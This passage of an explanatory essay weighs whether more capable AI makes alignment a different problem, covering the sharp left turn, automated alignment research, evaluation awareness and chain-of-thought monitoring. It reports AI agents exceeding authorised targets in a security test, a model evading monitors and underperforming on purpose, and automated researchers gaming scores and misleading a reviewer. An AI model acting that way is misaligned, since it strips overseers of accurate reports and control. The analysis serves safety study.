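The reply doesn't show that people can find every explanation in a reasonable time. Deutsch also argues that anyone who claims a limit on understanding has to explain why the limit exists. Otherwise, he says, the claim is no better than an appeal to the supernatural, because people could make the same claim about anything. This is a fair criticism of someone who picks one mystery and declares it permanently beyond us. It is less convincing against the general expectation that a finite mind will miss some ideas. People can expect this without knowing which ideas, just as biologists can expect to find new species without being able to name them.

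Deutsch and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because both think that very different minds could reach the same ideas, given enough time and better equipment. The argument for universal explainers suggests that people might one day catch up with a more capable AI, but it leaves open whether that would take a week or a million years.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, compares humans with chimpanzees. The two lineages separated several million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have broadly the same design. Yet people do mathematics and have gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees do nothing comparable. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in a brain can make entirely new domains accessible, and that improvements to an AI might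 have a similar effect.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in a 2018 essay that the comparison between chimpanzees and humans is misleading about AI. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, and hardly at all for science or technology, so it is unsurprising that a few simple changes made humans far better at those things. Humans have a much smaller advantage on the tasks that chimpanzees did evolve for. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately look for useful abilities, so they should find any easy improvements early and in small steps.

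Yudkowsky and Christiano are partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky's comparison is good evidence that one kind of mind can pose questions that a similar mind can't. Christiano doesn't dispute that, but he disputes how suddenly AI will gain such abilities. His argument is strongest for abilities that developers can measure. They have good tests of whether a model can prove a theorem, but no good test of whether it can choose an important research question. If AI does make a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans, it may well be in an ability that nobody is measuring.

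Part of the gap between the species may also come from culture. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The total then levels off at

1 / (1 − share passed on)

If half survives each time, the total levels off at 2 units, compared with 10 if 90% survives and 100 if 99% does. If nothing is lost, it grows forever. A small improvement in language or teaching could take a species from a few tricks to science, even if no individual brain became much better at having ideas. But individual brains must matter too. Bostrom points out that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond those of any other animal.

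Brain size alone can't explain the gap. Gwern gives neuron counts of 760 million for a cat, 86 billion for a person and 267 billion for an elephant. He thinks elephants need many of their neurons to control their large bodies, so how a brain uses its neurons must matter as well as their number.

Deutsch thinks the difference is mostly in the software. He guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. He illustrates what animals lack with a dog caught in a bush, which just shakes itself because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to get free. But people make milder versions of the same mistake. In the six-coin puzzle, they kept choosing whichever move seemed to bring them closer to the goal. This suggests the boundary between animal and human minds may be less sharp than Deutsch thinks.

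We have only one example of a species crossing whatever boundary there is. It can't tell us whether there is another one above us.

### Does computational hardness limit AI?

Some critics argue that hard problems will keep AI from getting far ahead of people. Gwern reconstructs the argument from essays by Ramez Naam and by Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft:

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, for example NP-hard.
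2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five hold, even a very capable AI would change little. Gwern thinks each of them is false or doubtful.

The first two depend on needing an exact answer in the worst case, and most practical tasks don't. The travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, but researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 locations. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest. Naam's main example was chemistry, including protein folding. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the structures of many proteins accurately without solving the general problem.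 Myhrvold contrasted hard mathematics with chess and Go, which computers had already mastered. But perfect play in those games also becomes intractable on larger boards, and a program only has to play better than its opponent.

These escapes don't always work. A comment on the LessWrong page for *Complexity no bar to AI* argues that complexity theory is still a decent guide to what is hard in practice, especially when it covers typical cases and approximate answers. For instance, guaranteeing a good approximate answer to 3-SAT can be as hard as guaranteeing an exact one. Chaotic systems such as the planets' orbits are also hard for anyone to predict far ahead, even approximately.

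The third premise leaves out differences in speed, hardware and method between agents that face the same theoretical limits. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that if P differs from NP, the resulting limits probably apply to human brains as much as to computers. To surpass people, an AI would only need better rules of thumb than theirs, not an efficient way to solve every NP problem.

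Gwern argues against the fourth and fifth premises that small advantages can bring large rewards, especially in competition. Even a small edge can decide a contest if it applies to every move. He uses chess ratings to calculate that the 2016 program Komodo would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we treat that as the chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

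Naam also argues that the difficulty of the problem would slow an AI that tried to improve itself. If the effort of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, he writes, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. But that calculation doesn't account for the team having already built something twice as intelligent as itself. If the AI works twice as productively as the team for the same length of time, the square rule gives a successor √2 times as intelligent as the AI, or 2.8 times the team's level. The next two generations would reach 3.4 and 3.7 times the team's level, and later ones would approach 4.

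Under this rule, progress would still level off, as Naam says in his follow-up article, but only if each generation had the same time and hardware. Gwern points out that a capable AI could obtain more of both. He adds that a limit well above human level would still leave the AI far ahead of us.

A recent version of the argument is *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, from the investment firm Pebblebed. It argues that any AI, however clever, faces hard problems, just as people do, and proposes restraining AI with deliberately chosen ones, as cryptography restrains people who want to read secret messages. But most of the relevant hardness is conjectured rather than proved, and AI models may already have refuted one such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An attacker can also avoid the hard problem altogether. Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency has tapped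 cables, stolen keys and tampered with computers in the post, which is far easier than breaking a good cipher.

Complexity theory rules out an all-powerful AI. For example, no program can correctly decide whether every other program halts. But the theorems of complexity theory are about problems that someone has already stated, and a capable mind can often state a different one. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates badly. Engineers could spend years improving its vision, or they could paint lines on the floor. Physicists made a similar choice with gases when they stopped asking where each molecule goes and asked about averages instead. If a more capable mind has an advantage that extra speed can't match, it may be noticing which question to replace.

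## Does AI safety become a different problem at higher capability?

Parts of AI safety become different problems as AI systems get more capable. The most important change is that developers may not get a second chance after a failure. The practical question for safety researchers is whether the methods now used for alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) will still work on much more capable systems. A system that finds options its developers never thought of is hard to test, because nobody knows which situations to include.

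### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the best-known argument that present methods will fail in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). It runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, an AI's capabilities will start to generalise far beyond its training. It will master fields such as physics and bioengineering well enough to threaten the whole world.
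2. The alignment it acquired in training will not generalise in the same way.
3. Methods that worked until then will therefore fail together, just as the AI becomes dangerous.

Soares calls this transition the "sharp left turn". It doesn't require an AI that redesigns itself, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

He supports both premises with human evolution. Like Yudkowsky, he points to how far people have surpassed chimpanzees. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but people never adopted that as their goal. They enjoy food and sex for their own sake, and once they understood reproduction they invented contraception.

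Soares thinks capabilities generalise better than alignment does because accurate thinking helps with almost every training task, so many different tasks strengthen the same skills. Nothing comparable pushes a system towards the goals its developers want, because a system can think accurately while pursuing almost any goal. Most goals also give a system a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve them once it is switched off. Training a system to accept shutdown might therefore work only until the system is capable enough to act on that reason.

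He doesn't think alignment differs much in kind from other scientific problems. The special difficulty is that people probably have to solve it before they have much experience with the systems in question, because an early accident could kill everyone.

### Objections to the argument

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Models have learned some narrow skills suddenly during training, but suddenly mastering many sciences would be a much larger change.

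The analogy with evolution is also loose. A commenter on Soares's post argued that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so the analogy alone can't show which methods will fail. Soares accepts that developers, unlike evolution, can foresee the problem and adjust their training.

The same commenter asked why an AI should start pursuing goals coherently at about the time it becomes superhuman at science. Mass and energy are equivalent, but people learned to harness enormous amounts of energy without learning to turn it into large amounts of matter. If scientific ability similarly comes well before a consistent tendency to resist shutdown, people could use AIs as scientists to work on alignment in the meantime.

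*To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* accepts Soares's claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment, but argues that this alone doesn't make alignment extremely hard. The claim doesn't establish how far alignment generalises. Similarly, a driver who knows that a car's engine will outlast its brakes still doesn't know whether the brakes will last the journey.

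### Does the problem change, or only the stakes?

Some researchers divide the alignment problem by capability level because they expect different failures at each. A weak system may do harm because it misunderstands what people want, and greater capability should fix that misunderstanding. But a system about as capable as people might carry out a hidden plan to gain power, which a weak system can't do. A far more capable system may reason with concepts that people can't follow, and restricting it to plans that people can check might make it much less useful. It may also be able to predict its own behaviour accurately, which would make alignment easier if developers could get it to answer honestly.

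Others reply that the core problem is the same at every level of capability. A system, whether a route-planning app or a superintelligence, is misaligned whenever it could have done what its user wanted but did something else. Higher capability changes how much harm this does. On this definition, a robot that breaks a vase because it didn't detect the vase has a capability problem. If it breaks the vase because its goal doesn't mention vases, it has an alignment problem. A more capable robot will stop making the first mistake but may still make the second.

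The disagreement is largely about which difficulties to call alignment. Both sides can accept that the available solutions change as systems become more capable. With a weak system, a person can check the output at a crucial step and catch most errors, but that stops working once the person can't tell good output from bad. The goal is the same, but reaching it takes a new method, much as the chessboard with an isolated corner takes an idea beyond counting colours.

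### Using each generation to align the next

Gradualists think developers can get from present systems to superhuman ones in small steps. Each generation's failures provide evidence about the next, and AIs that seem safe can help people study their successors.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) describe a version of this plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* before criticising it. The plan starts with an agent that isn't scheming, meaning it isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. That agent helps people study and test a slightly more capable one, which helps with the next, and so on. Before deploying each new agent, people and AIs estimate the probability that it is scheming.

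Developers can use one model's failure to test the next. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In response, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and its successor, Astra, never did. These are the company's own figures, and a test based on a known failure can't show whether Astra fails in new ways.

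The AI helpers also don't need perfect motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that flawed motives are most dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. It argues that they are less worrying in AIs of intermediate capability, which would do much of the safety work.

### The first mistake that nobody can correct

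The plan could still fail at the first mistake that nobody can correct. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Physicists could be wrong about this for decades and still correct the mistake through experiments and a new theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on correcting their errors this way, because they can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. If they wrongly judge it safe and deploy it, they may never be able to revise that judgement.

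The main worry is that AIs will produce research that is convincing but wrong. Training them to produce research that human reviewers approve of removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AIs may also make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could tell from the name what the test is for.

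Even correct studies can lead to the wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose researchers start with a 50% estimate that an agent is scheming, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same assumption, and there is still a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case the studies provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, about 50 times as high.

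### Can developers still see what a model is doing?

The gradualist plan needs good evidence about each generation, and two recent trends could make that harder to get. The first is rising evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will seem safer than it is. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. In a later study, OpenAI examined how reasoning about being tested increased in o3 and newer models during training aimed at capabilities. It noted that this awareness had already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

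Whether evaluation awareness rises with model size is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, but leaves out the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes Qwen and finds no steady rise within either of two families. It uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and scores it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the best score fell from 0.756 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.586 for the 27-billion-parameter model. A probe can miss information that a model stores in another form, so the lower score doesn't prove that larger models notice tests less often.

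The second trend concerns how easily developers can monitor a reasoning model's written working, known as its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes also evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

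OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less in it could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

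Future models could also become harder to monitor because of how companies design them. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more reasoning before writing anything. The safety experts who objected mainly feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, not that Astra itself had become harder to monitor. Monitoring would then fail because of a design choice, even if models had not crossed any particular level of capability.

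### AI systems that do alignment research

The best evidence for the gradualist plan comes from an experiment with automated researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, hallucination and telling users what they want to hear. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small open model, and checked the scores. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

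The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't generalise.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because they had about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

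Another experiment came closer to what the gradualist plan requires, because the model being trained was slightly more capable than its trainer. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The result is encouraging, but the capability gap was very small and the early version had already received some alignment training.

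The agents also had clear scores to aim for, while Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research without them. For example, nobody can write a benchmark for a failure that nobody has thought of. Even with clear scores, the researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a banned method.

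Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only when a model works for days. Each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes. Such a lag would be a gradual version of Soares's second premise.

### Which view predicted these results?

Gradualists predicted that AIs could help align other AIs, including slightly stronger ones, and the automated researchers fit that prediction well. Their success is also consistent with Soares's view. He wrote in 2022 that systems would improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, and that this would give people a false sense of security. Astra's better alignment scores therefore don't count against his view, but they don't support it much because gradualists expected such improvements too.

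Rising evaluation awareness and falling monitorability best fit the view that different capability levels bring different problems, because a weak model can't recognise a subtle test or control what its reasoning reveals. Soares can treat both trends as early signs that old methods will fail, while gradualists can answer that developers noticed the changes and still have time to respond. But the trends are a bigger problem for the gradualists, whose plan depends on the evidence that these trends make less reliable.

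Soares predicts that many safety methods will fail at once, and none of these studies found that. This is only weak evidence against him, because he doesn't say when the turn will come. He admits it is awkward that people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a turn, could change his mind, but he doesn't specify the levels.

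Forecasts would be a better test. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict each generation's failures from what researchers knew about the previous one. If its forecasts stayed accurate as capabilities rose, even for failures nobody had seen before, the gradualist case would be much stronger. If they were accurate for several generations and then missed many failures at once, the evidence would favor Soares, but developers might learn this too late to act on it.
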